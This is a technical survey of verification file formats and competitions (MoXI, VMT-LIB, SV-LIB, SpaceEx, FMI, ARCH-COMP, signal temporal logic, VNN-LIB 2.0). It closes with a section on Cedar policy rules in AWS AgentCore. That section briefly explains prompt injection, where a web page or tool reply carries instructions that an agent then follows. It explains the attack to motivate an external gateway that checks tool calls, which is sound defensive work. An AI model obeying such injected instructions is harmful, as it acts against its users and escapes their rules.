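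Benchmarks and competitions have come slowly. *Extending the MoXI Eco System* (2024) announced an annual comparison of tools, MoXI-Comp, but listed it as "just proposed". Ten months later, slides by Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2025), also titled *MoXIchecker*, still had a competition on their wish list, along with a parser in C or C++ and benchmarks with fairness conditions, quantifiers and more data types. The comparison in those slides used 453 tasks, while HWMCC's pool of BTOR2 benchmarks that year was about 45 times as large. Johannsen and colleagues had hoped that HWMCC would add MoXI tracks, but all four tracks at HWMCC (2025) used BTOR2 or AIGER.

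The slides also report that MoXI's JSON version nests expressions so deeply that Python's built-in JSON parser cannot load many of the tasks. MoXI's designers had added this version so that developers could use ready-made parsers. JANI stores expressions as JSON trees for the same reason, so large JANI formulas could run into the same limit.

VMT-LIB, an older rival to MoXI from the Italian institute FBK, also describes transition systems in SMT-LIB. It labels ordinary formulas as the initial condition, the transition condition or a property. The nuXmv developers still maintain it, and FBK's *New API and bug fixes* lists fixes to how the tool reads VMT files. Pono 2.0 added support for VMT-LIB but not yet for MoXI. Chien, Beyer and colleagues (2026) explain in their slides *From Programs to Circuits* that CPV, the verifier that turns C programs into circuits, also passes its transition relations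 along in VMT-LIB. Three of the four people who wrote those slides also wrote MoXIchecker. CPV probably uses VMT-LIB because it parses C with Kratos2, which already writes VMT-LIB.

### One more standard

The case for MoXI is that it addresses limitations of existing languages. BTOR2 cannot represent unbounded integers, real numbers or a system's division into components, and SMV has no well-maintained open-source tool. MoXI has a public definition and a standard format for error traces, and a 700-line checker shows that supporting it can take little code.

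Each new common language is one more for tool developers to support. In November 2025, Beyer, Ernst and colleagues published *SV-LIB 1.0*, which defines a third format based on SMT-LIB, this time for programs. They object that MoXI and VMT-LIB represent transition systems and so have no loops or procedures, and that neither can express witnesses in its own input language. SV-LIB can, for proofs as well as error traces. These are good reasons for a separate format for software verification, but linking VMT-LIB, MoXI and SV-LIB to each other would take up to six one-way translators before anybody connects a tool. All three borrow SMT-LIB's expressions, though, so a developer who supports one can reuse much of that code for the next, and mainly has to deal with how each describes a system.

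MoXI's designers avoided some of the obstacles that JANI's designers had identified by keeping the language small and consulting the developers of AIGER, BTOR2, nuXmv and VMT before settling it. The remaining obstacle is that developers of established tools need a reason to add another language. Competitions have often provided one. BTOR2 appeared in 2018 and had HWMCC tracks a year later, and SV-LIB was in SV-COMP within months. In both cases, as with PDDL, people who designed the format also helped to run the competition. MoXI's designers would have to persuade the organizers of another competition to adopt it, or get MoXI-Comp started.

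## Hybrid-system formats in control engineering

MoXI can only approximate systems such as the braking robot, which control engineers describe with hybrid automata. Researchers have been proposing common file formats for these automata since about 2002, but most tools still have their own.

Each mode of a hybrid automaton, such as "heater on" or "heater off", has differential equations and a staying condition, which must hold while the system is in that mode. A transition between modes has a guard, a condition on the continuous variables that permits the switch. It can also have a reset, which changes the variables when the switch happens. For example, a model of a bouncing ball uses a reset to reverse the ball's velocity when it hits the floor.

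### A thermostat that may switch, or must

Suppose it is 10°C outside and the heater could eventually bring a room to 30°C. With x for the temperature and time in hours, a thermostat could look like this:

| Mode | Equation | Staying condition | Guard for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | dx/dt = −0.5(x − 10) | x ≥ 18 | x ≤ 19 |
| on | dx/dt = −0.5(x − 30) | x ≤ 22 | x ≥ 21 |

The temperature doesn't jump when the heater switches, so there are no resets. If the room starts at 20°C with the heater off, its temperature after t hours is x = 10 + 10e^(−0.5t). The room reaches 19°C after 12.6 minutes and would reach 18°C after 26.8 minutes if the heater stayed off.

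If the system *must* switch as soon as a guard becomes true, the heater comes on at 19°C and goes off at 21°C, and the temperature then stays between the two. If the system only *may* switch, the heater can stay off until the staying condition forces a change at 18°C, and stay on until 22°C. The property "never below 18.5°C" therefore holds under the "must" reading but fails under the "may" reading, because the room can drop below 18.5°C after 19.5 minutes.

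*The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Althoff et al., 2025) uses the "may" reading, in which a model can switch modes when the condition holds but does not have to. The paper notes that this freedom helps to model complex or partly known systems, but can make a model very hard to verify or even simulate. In simulation languages such as Stateflow, part of the Simulink package, a model normally switches as soon as the condition holds, because a simulator has to produce one particular run.

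If a translator ignores the difference and passes a "may" model to a "must" tool, the tool leaves out cases where the thermostat switches late and can wrongly report the room as safe. Passing a "must" model to a "may" tool adds behaviours, which can cause false alarms, but a "safe" verdict still holds. Tightening the staying condition for "off" to x ≥ 19 is an easy fix here, because it forces the system to leave "off" at 19°C. But a "must" language doesn't need staying conditions, and if the translator doesn't add any, the heater can stay off forever in the translated model.

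### HSIF, CIF, SpaceEx and FMI

The Hybrid Systems Interchange Format (HSIF) came from MoBIES, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in the early 2000s. The developers of three tools, Charon, CheckMate and HyVisual, worked on it with users of Simulink and Stateflow. An HSIF file describes a network of hybrid automata. Its developers wanted to move models between very different tools, but they also wanted the format to have a complete, executable semantics, and these aims conflicted. A complete semantics has to specify, for example, whether an enabled transition may or must be taken, and a tool that uses a different rule can't use the file as it stands. Within a few years, other groups were proposing successors.

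One successor was the Compositional Interchange Format (CIF), from the European research network HYCON. It covers a general class of hybrid systems, including automata that communicate through shared variables and channels. Its designers gave it a formal semantics so that people writing translators could prove that their translations preserved a model's essential properties. Few formats offer this much, but JANI's designers noted that other tools did not adopt it. CIF remains in the Eclipse ESCET toolkit as a language for designing supervisory controllers.

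The SpaceEx format began as the XML input language of a single reachability tool. It stays close to the mathematical definition. A base component is one hybrid automaton, and a network component connects several. Other tools adopted the format partly through a translator, HyST. Bak, Bogomolov and Johnson observed in *Hyst* (2015) that reachability tools had roughly the same semantics but "drastically different model description languages". This made it hard to try one model in several tools or to compare their methods. Techniques that rewrite a model to make it easier to analyse also reached few of the tools they could have helped.

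HyST reads SpaceEx files and writes input for the tools HyCreate, Flow* and dReach. CPS-VO's *HyST Home Page* calls the SpaceEx language a "quasi-standard" for hybrid systems. According to verivital's *HyST* repository, the project started in 2014 from an existing SpaceEx parser. People still use HyST. For example, *Modeling, Translation, and Analysis of Different examples using Simulink, Stateflow, SpaceEx* (2025) presents four benchmarks with HyST as the translation tool.

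SpaceEx probably spread further than HSIF or CIF because its users already agreed on most of the semantics. The field as a whole does not. Abate and colleagues cite a 2005 survey that found five fundamentally different semantics for hybrid automata alone.

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) avoids the problem by not exchanging equations in readable form. A project led by the car maker Daimler published version 1.0 in 2010, and the Modelica Association now maintains the standard. An FMI file is a zip archive that usually contains compiled code, along with an XML list of the model's variables. Any program that supports the standard can load the code, set the inputs, advance the time and read the outputs, so a car maker can combine a supplier's brake model with its own engine model without seeing the supplier's equations.

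FMI has been by far the most successful of the four formats, and well over a hundred simulation tools support it. But for verification, it helps only with testing. A tool can run the compiled model thousands of times in search of a violation, but it can't compute all possible behaviours because it doesn't have access to the equations. The compiled code also has to compute one particular next state, so whoever exported the thermostat model has already decided when the thermostat switches.

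### ARCH-COMP without a common language

A reachability tool starts with a set of initial states, computes a set covering every state the system could reach over the next short interval, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe. Exact sets are rarely computable, so the tool uses slightly larger ones. If they become too large, they overlap the unsafe region even though the system never enters it, and the tool returns "unknown".

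ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2017, compares hybrid-system verification tools without requiring a common input language. Its reports describe each problem in prose and equations, with a formal model where possible. Participants write the problem in their own tool's language, choose the settings for each problem and submit a package that the organisers can rerun. Abate and colleagues explain that efforts to define an interchange format have not had widespread success, and that in practice each tool has its own way of specifying models and properties.

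Because people translate the problems by hand, they sometimes solve the wrong one. The organisers have never caught anyone cheating, but several good results came from errors in a model or specification. Participants can read each other's submissions, which helps catch these errors. Witnesses, which are trajectories that violate the specification, would help more, but an exact trajectory usually involves irrational numbers that a file can't store. A small set guaranteed to contain a violating trajectory would be a practical substitute, but no tool yet outputs one.

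The track for linear equations went furthest towards a shared format, adopting SpaceEx files for all its benchmarks. Even so, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) states that JuliaReach, one of the track's two participants, parses SpaceEx files for some models and builds the others in the Julia language. The other was CORA, a MATLAB toolbox. Nine tools took part in 2018, and SpaceEx itself last appeared in the overview's lists for this track in 2021.

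Results in the same track can depend heavily on details that a loose description might omit. One benchmark is a beam fixed at one end and pulled at the other, with 2,000 variables in its largest version. JuliaReach needed 3.7 seconds when the load was uncertain but constant, and 869 seconds when it could vary over time. A discrete-time version of the varying case, which checks the beam only at fixed instants, took 6.5 seconds. The report rightly lists these results separately, because each proves something different.

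The nonlinear track is less strict. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a benchmark in which a car follows a planned path while disturbances that can change arbitrarily within fixed limits affect its steering and acceleration. Of six tools, three verified the car: JuliaReach in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. The results table lists the same "Yes" for all three, although JuliaReach's developers replaced each disturbance with an unknown constant because the tool doesn't support disturbances that change over time.

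A swing shows why this simplification matters. Suppose its position obeys x″ = −x + w, where w is a push of at most 0.1 in either direction. Starting from rest at the centre, a constant push moves the swing at most 0.2 from the centre. If the push reverses at the end of every swing, the distance grows to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on without limit. The car is probably safe, because its controller corrects deviations and CORA verified it without this simplification, but JuliaReach's result doesn't establish that.

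The other three tools did not produce a result for the car. Ariadne could not yet handle the piecewise-constant inputs. PRoTECT accepts only polynomial equations, and the car's equations contain a cosine. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, completed its proof, but a bug from a recent rewrite made it fail the final check that it had proved the original statement.

Tools also differ in how they represent the reachable sets they return. CORA and JuliaReach can use shapes more complicated than boxes. *Verse* (2026) therefore compared its own tool with these two on six ARCH-COMP benchmarks by measuring the diagonal of the box around each set.

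Probabilistic models are even harder to share. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced simplified benchmarks for tools that were "previously not directly comparable". *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) lists no tool from that category among those rerun.

### Neural networks as controllers

In another ARCH-COMP track, a neural network controls a physical system (the plant). The network reads the plant's state at regular intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmarks. Most of the networks are tiny by current standards, with under a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers.

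For a benchmark, participants get the network as an ONNX file (a common format for trained networks), the plant as a MATLAB function from which they can copy the equations, and the requirement as plain text. This leaves several things for each team to interpret.

The tool immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so its developers removed the sampling from every benchmark they attempted. In the Single Pendulum benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds and must bring the pendulum's angle into a given range within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because immrax analyzed a different system, in which the controller acts continuously.

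Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can often choose among three accelerations that comply with the advice, and the requirement covers every choice. Some tools can't handle all the choices efficiently, so the rules let them always use the middle one or always use the worst. For one of the four initial climb rates, the aircraft stays clear with the middle choice but not with the worst, so the requirement fails. JuliaReach ran only the middle choice and reported this case as verified.

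CORA's "verified" result for CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, covers only about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume of starting states, because each of the four ranges was cut to 40% of its length. The report discloses all of these changes, but a reader who sees only the tick marks would miss most of them.

Plain-text descriptions can also be ambiguous about what counts as success. The description of the Attitude Control benchmark gives an unsafe region, then says the aim is to show that the requirement does *not* hold. The benchmark is listed as verified for three tools. The table for immrax lists it as falsified, but the accompanying text says the tool verified it.

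Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format similar to VNN-LIB, which is used by tools that verify neural networks in isolation. They also suggest that a single file could specify how the network connects to the plant, how often it acts and what the system must satisfy. Such a file would have made the changes to Single Pendulum and VerticalCAS much easier to spot, though it would not have given immrax support for sampling.

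### Signal temporal logic

Many industrial models are too complicated for reachability analysis, so engineers search for violations by simulation, a method called falsification. They write the requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which applies "always" and "eventually" to real-valued signals over time intervals. For example, "the speed v stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds" is written `always[0,20] v < 120`.

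An STL formula has a robustness value as well as a truth value. For "v < 120" at one moment, it is 120 − v. "Always" takes the minimum over the time window and "eventually" takes the maximum. Here are two runs, with three readings each to keep the sum short:

```
run A: min(120 − 90, 120 − 112, 120 − 105) = min(30,  8, 15) =  8
run B: min(120 − 90, 120 − 123, 120 − 105) = min(30, −3, 15) = −3
```

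Run A satisfies the requirement with 8 to spare, and run B violates it by 3. A search program can therefore rank a peak of 112 as closer to a violation than a peak of 60, although both satisfy the formula. If the speed had been reduced to an event such as "too fast", runs with these two peaks would look the same.

The robustness value depends on the units, however. One benchmark requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. The robustness of an "if–then" formula is the larger of the margin by which the "if" part fails and the margin by which the "then" part holds. If the engine peaks at 3,200 revolutions per minute and the speed peaks at 30, the robustness is max(200, 5) = 200. If the speed peaks at 34 instead, the run is closer to breaking the speed limit, but the robustness is still 200. ForeSee, one of the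 tools in the competition, uses a modified definition to avoid this problem.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight falsification tools and found no overall winner. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. On the 120 speed limit, with inputs in a fixed format, random testing never found a violation. GLLMPro, which asks GPT-5 to propose inputs, found one with its first simulation in all ten attempts. Its prompts keep the signals' original names, and anyone who knows that the inputs are called "throttle" and "brake" would try full throttle first. Names have no role in the formal semantics, so a translator could correctly replace "throttle" with "u1", but this would probably make GLLMPro less effective.

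STL resembles the temporal logic used in model checkers, but its formulas don't translate directly into statements about discrete events. For example, a continuous signal has no next state. One benchmark requirement is that after a car shifts into first gear, it stays there for 2.5 seconds. To express "shifts into", the organisers defined "next" as "at some moment between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds from now". Different bounds could change which gear shifts count.

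Sampling also causes problems. FalCAuN, another participant, converts signals into sequences of symbols so that it can use an ordinary LTL model checker. For a benchmark with five cars in a line, it places control points five seconds apart. Suppose the gap between two cars must eventually exceed 15. If it does so only for two seconds between control points, the requirement is met, but a tool that checks only those points reports a violation. FalCAuN can now consider the highest and lowest values between control points, but this doesn't fully solve the problem for nested formulas. The competition's validator failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's results for this reason.

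The organisers introduced the validator to catch such discrepancies. Participants submit the input signals they found, and the validator independently reruns them. It once rejected valid inputs because their values had been rounded in the CSV file. The rules required a throttle below 61.2 degrees, and some inputs were so close to the limit that the file recorded them as exactly 61.2.

Other researchers now commonly use the benchmarks. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the 2025 models and rules but leaves out the pacemaker model because its code was missing from the public repository of Ψ-TaLiRo, one of the participating tools.

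### Barrier certificates and safety filters

A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe without the need to compute its reachable sets. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero at every starting state, above zero at every unsafe state, and never increases along a trajectory. B therefore stays at or below zero, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

The braking robot has a simple one. Let d be its distance from the obstacle and v its speed, and take B = v²/4 − d. At the start, d is 1 and v is below 2, so B is negative. Past the obstacle, d is negative, so B is positive. Under full braking, the speed falls by 2 m/s every second and the distance shrinks at rate v, so

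dB/dt = (v/2) × (−2) + v = 0.

B stays where it started, below zero, and the robot stops in time.

A safety filter applies the same idea while the system runs. It leaves the controller's commands alone as long as B is safely below zero, and replaces them with full braking when B reaches zero. The controller can be anything, including an unverified neural network, as long as the equations for the robot are right and the filter acts quickly enough.

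Both methods need only the equations, the relevant sets and the limits on the controls, which would fit in a short file, but the user has to enter them in whatever way the tool requires. PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial barrier certificates, takes its input through a graphical interface or Python function calls, as Geretti and colleagues describe. A problem prepared for PRoTECT is therefore a Python script or a filled-in form, and moving it to CORA means rewriting the equations in MATLAB.

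## VNN-LIB: a query standard for neural network verifiers

Hybrid-system tools lack a common language, but tools that check a neural network on its own have shared one since 2021. They read the network from one file, in the ONNX format, and the property to check from another, in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB spread through a yearly competition even though its designers had left parts of it undefined. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, is an attempt to define those parts.

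### What a neural network verifier decides

A trained network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. A verifier takes the network, limits on its inputs and a constraint on its outputs, and decides whether any permitted input leads to an output that meets the constraint. The user normally describes the *bad* outputs, so "unsat" means that the network is safe, and "sat" comes with an input that produces a bad output.

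Suppose a network sets the speed of the braking robot. Its input x is the distance to the obstacle in metres, and its output y is a speed in metres per second:

h = max(0, x − 0.25)

y = 2h

The first step is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The robot has to stay below 2 m/s with an obstacle 1 metre ahead, so the question is whether the network ever commands 2 m/s or more when the obstacle is within a metre. If the distance x is between 0 and 1, then x − 0.25 is between −0.25 and 0.75, the ReLU output h is between 0 and 0.75, and the commanded speed y is between 0 and 1.5. The network therefore never commands 2 m/s or more in this range.

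In larger networks, such intervals soon become too wide, because the calculation ignores that many units depend on the same inputs. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. A ReLU is either "off" or "on", and in each case it is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The networks in ACAS Xu, a well-known aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, have 300 units each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good verifiers split only where the bounds don't settle the answer. Three tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

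Apart from a line with the version number, the robot's query looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network speed
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 2.0))
```

The query doesn't contain the weight 2 or the offset 0.25. Those are in the ONNX file.

### One file for the network, one for the question

ONNX was already a common format for moving trained models between machine-learning frameworks. An ONNX file holds a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, together with the trained weights. A VNN-LIB query refers to a network stored in a separate file, whereas an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) defend this separation, arguing that it lets a verifier check the exact file that will be deployed.

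It also makes queries reusable. ACAS Xu has 45 networks and ten properties. Four properties apply to every network and six apply to one network each, so 55 files define the 186 problems.

The format's first version borrowed its syntax from SMT-LIB. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023), Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues restricted the format to a subset of ONNX operators whose meaning they considered well enough understood. By then the competition VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, had been using a preliminary version for two years. VNN-COMP's website gives SMT-LIB as an example of how standard formats have helped other fields advance.

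The competition gave developers a strong reason to make their tools read the format, as the planning and hardware competitions had done for PDDL and BTOR2. The tools also had to read it correctly, since a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems.

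### What version 1.0 left open

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools ended up accepting slightly different languages.

Even the meaning of a constraint on the outputs was unclear. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise-control network whose acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. They describe the output constraints as a safe zone, so their file would contain those two limits. VNN-COMP's rules treat the constraints as describing a *counterexample*. Given the same file, a VNN-COMP tool would therefore look for an input that leads to an acceleration between −3 and 1, find one immediately and report a violation. The competition's rules settled the meaning for participants, but somebody who had only the 2023 paper could easily have written the opposite of what they meant.

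The paper is also inconsistent about how to number the elements of a tensor, a multi-dimensional array such as an image. One of its two notations gives each element a single number. The text describes the numbering as row by row, but the printed formula numbers the elements column by column. For the pixel in row 2, column 3 of a 28 × 28 image, counting from zero, the text's rule gives 2 × 28 + 3 = 59 and the formula gives 2 + 28 × 3 = 86.

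Users also ran into limits on what they could ask. The robot's real requirement is that it can stop in the distance it has. It needs y²/4 metres, so it is in danger when y² > 4x, a condition that relates the output to the input. The LinearizeNN benchmark has a requirement of this kind and works around VNN-LIB with an added connection that copies the network's inputs to its outputs. The ml4acopf benchmark, on power grids, needs sines and cosines, which are also built into the network.

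The NN4Sys work went further. One of the systems to be verified was a database index made of several networks, in which the first selects which network runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so the index was replaced with one larger network trained for the purpose. A proof about that network does not carry over to the original index. Merging networks has a similar drawback, as Roy and colleagues point out, because the verifier no longer checks the files that will run. If the merged file contains two copies of one network, the verifier also can't reuse results about one copy for the other.

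The last problem was that VNN-LIB's developers had to give exact meanings to queries about ONNX networks, which had no exact meaning themselves. ONNX's documentation describes the operators informally, and new releases keep changing the format. A working group formed in 2024 to define a safety-related subset of ONNX precisely, but it has not announced a release date.

### The least that a network format must supply

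Roy and colleagues solved this by listing everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a network format. They call the list a "network theory", and a format has to supply three kinds of thing:

- **Notation.** This covers the available number types, the representation of tensors and models, a way to refer to the output of any node inside a model, and a list of the model's final outputs.
- **Checks.** The format must determine whether a written number such as 1.1 belongs to a given type, whether a tensor or model has the claimed type and shape, whether a node output exists, and whether two models have the same structure.
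- **Meanings.** Each number type stands for a set of values, and each model for a mathematical function. The format must also define comparison and arithmetic on its numbers.

The rest of VNN-LIB refers only to this list. If a future ONNX release adds a new floating-point type, the ONNX entry is updated and the standard stays the same. The solver reads the ONNX version from the model file, so a query does not name one. If a query's models use different versions, the solver must currently report an error.

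VNN-LIB 2.0 gives a query an exact meaning only once somebody has specified exactly what an ONNX model computes, and nobody has yet done so for the whole format. To fill this gap, the organisers of VNN-COMP run every reported counterexample through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and treat its output as the network's output.

### Types, semantics and a second copy of the network

A version 2.0 query declares its networks first and then makes assertions about them. The robot's real requirement now takes one line, which replaces the last assertion in the earlier query:

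```
(assert (> (* Y[0] Y[0]) (* 4.0 X[0])))
```

The answer is still "unsat" for distances up to 1 metre, but it becomes "sat" if the limit on x rises to 2 metres. At 2 metres the network commands 3.5 m/s, and the robot would need about 3.06 metres to stop.

A query can also declare the same network twice. Suppose the robot should never go slower just because the obstacle is further away:

```
(declare-network near
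  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input  U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line marks both declarations as referring to the same model file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also constrain values inside a network. VNN-LIB still lacks sines and cosines, so ml4acopf would still need its workaround.

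The type system rejects queries that make no mathematical sense. An index must fit the declared shape, so a query cannot refer to row 30 of a 28-row image. The row and column are now written separately, as in `X[2,3]`. Both sides of a comparison must have the same number type. The standard does not even allow adding a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one, although converting the 16-bit number to 32 bits is harmless.

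Networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, but many verifiers analyse them as if they used exact real numbers. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, an input of 0.25 comes out as 0.25. In 32-bit floating point it comes out as 0, because the sum is rounded to 16,777,216. A proof that positive inputs always give positive outputs would therefore be correct for real numbers but wrong for the deployed network. Roy and colleagues included the type `real` because they did not want to exclude verifiers that reason this way. Users who choose it accept the risk of such errors, and can write `float32` instead to request an answer about the arithmetic that will actually run.

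The formal semantics computes the value of every declared variable from the model files and a choice of inputs, then checks whether all the assertions are true. The query is satisfiable if they are all true for some choice of inputs. This settles the confusion over safe zones, because assertions always describe the case the solver searches for.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the complete standard in Agda, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Agda rejects definitions that are incomplete or inconsistent with each other, so it catches gaps that a reader might miss. Anyone who wants to prove a solver correct can work from the Agda version's precise statement of the standard, but it does not show that any existing solver is correct.

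### Moving a solver to version 2.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) lists three steps for solver developers: add one of the ready-made parsers, rewrite the code that walks through the property, and support a new command-line format. The parser is a C++ library with Python and Julia versions. Daggitt also planned to send a team of students to help upgrade existing solvers.

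He reports that the new parsers are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. This figure is hard to interpret because the range is so wide and he names neither the solvers nor the test files. Parsing speed can matter for large queries. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses images with 150,528 input values, and a query that puts a lower and an upper limit on each needs 301,056 inequalities.

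Developers don't have to support the whole language at once. The standard defines fragments of it, like SMT-LIB's logics, and a solver can report through the command line which features it supports, such as only one network per query. VNN-LIB's solver database collects these reports so that users can search for a solver with the features they need. The VNN-LIB package for Python can convert queries into the form that earlier competitions used, so developers of an older solver can keep most of its code.

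VNN-COMP adopted version 2.0 in 2026. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track came in both versions, so the results there don't show which one a tool read. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0, with 50 problems each. Judging by their names, they cover nonlinear constraints, networks with the same structure, monotonicity, and networks with several kinds of input. Six of the 13 tools solved at least some of them:

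| Tool | Cruise control, nonlinear | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 49 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 49 | 40 | 50 | – |
| CORA | – | 32 | 47 | – |
| NNV | 19 | – | 50 | – |
| n2v | 39 | – | – | – |

That is quick for a standard seven months old. However, every solved problem in the last two columns had a counterexample, which a tool can sometimes find by trying inputs, so solving them did not require proving anything about two copies of a network. Among the other participants, SobolBox reads only version 1.0. Agate reads version 2.0, but with its own parser, which did not support strict inequalities such as `>`. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

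Vibecheck came second in both tracks, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With such agents, writing another parser is probably a much smaller obstacle than it was when JANI appeared in 2017, at least for a language with a precise definition.

In the cruise-control column, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 problems safe, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples for 17. That adds up to 51, so at least one problem must have received both verdicts, yet no tool lost points. This is probably because of a rounding rule. If a counterexample's output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the problem safe. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because a precise query language can't remove rounding differences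 between programs.

"Unsat" answers have no such check. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for them, although the organisers call this a long-term goal. Like SMT-LIB, VNN-LIB has no standard proof format.

### Why users need a language above it

VNN-LIB is a language for solvers and would be laborious to write by hand. It has no "for every" quantifier, no way to define a term once and reuse it, and no way to constrain a whole tensor at once. For a 28 × 28 image, the statement "no pixel changes by more than 0.01" becomes 1,568 inequalities, two per pixel, and each new image needs its own set.

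The numbers can also be hard to recognise because developers usually rescale a network's inputs before training. If they divided the robot's distances by 100, the limit of 1 metre becomes `(<= X[0] 0.01)`, and the query doesn't record the conversion. An engineer who writes 1.0 by mistake gets a valid query about distances up to 100 metres.

Higher-level languages let users write the general statement and have a program generate the queries. One of them is Vehicle, which is meant to express mathematical properties of networks "clearly and concisely", according to its *Specification language*. Daggitt works on both Vehicle and VNN-LIB. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* lists the solver Marabou as supported and others as under consideration. Marabou was not among the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, so users would benefit if Vehicle could write VNN-LIB for the solvers that took part. A similar tool, CAISAR,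 has written VNN-LIB since June 2023, but its release notes specify the form "as supported by" two particular solvers. This suggests that solvers accept different dialects of VNN-LIB, which version 2.0 is meant to end.

### Inputs and outputs, but no tool calls

The benchmark closest to language models is safeNLP, which concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human or avoid harmful medical advice. It uses a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units sorts into one of two classes. For each sentence, the benchmark generates rewordings and draws the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must determine whether the network puts the whole box in the right class. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found a misclassified point in 662. Such a point need not correspond to any real sentence, and a sentence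 with the same meaning can lie outside the box. Even a proof covers only the classifier, not the chatbot's reply.

Size is also a limit, because the networks in VNN-COMP are far smaller than the language models that run agents. The largest has 138 million weights, and the transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers because the proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

A VNN-LIB query describes a fixed number of passes through a network, a more basic limit that a faster solver would not remove. Version 2.0 could describe the robot's next three decisions, using three copies of the network and assertions that compute each distance from the previous speed. But an agent's run has no fixed length, and the ONNX file does not contain the steps between tool calls, in which the agent chooses its words and an outside program replies. The rule "never send an email after reading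 an untrusted web page unless the user has approved it" depends on which events happened and in what order, and VNN-LIB has no variables for events and no operator for "after".

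## Cedar and Dogwood: policy languages for agents' tool calls

The email rule that VNN-LIB can't express is typical of what companies want to enforce on AI agents. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop. The language model writes a tool call, such as "send this email to Ana". Ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing its next call. The model can affect the outside world only through these calls, so a gateway between the agent and its tools can check every call and refuse any that break the rules, without access to the model's weights.

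Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gateway as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The gateway's rule checker has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for it on the grounds that customers should treat the model as untrusted. A web page or a tool's reply can contain instructions that the model then follows, an attack called prompt injection. This can defeat rules in the agent's prompt but not rules in a separate program. However, the gateway only covers calls that pass through it.

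### Permit, forbid and refusal by default

Cedar is the language for these rules. AWS designed it for ordinary applications, to decide which users may do what, and in late 2025 moved it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* describes as a neutral home for young open-source projects. A rule names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource (what the action applies to), and it can add conditions. In AgentCore, each tool is an action, the gateway is the resource, and the arguments of the call appear under `context.input`. Two rules for a share-trading agent could be:

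```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SellShares", resource)
when { context.input.shares <= 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"SellShares", resource)
when { context.input.stock == "ACME" };
```

The gateway refuses any call that no `permit` rule covers, and a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, whatever the order of the rules. This agent can sell 50 shares of most companies. It can't sell 50 ACME shares because of the `forbid`, and it can't sell 200 shares of any company or send an email because no rule permits either.

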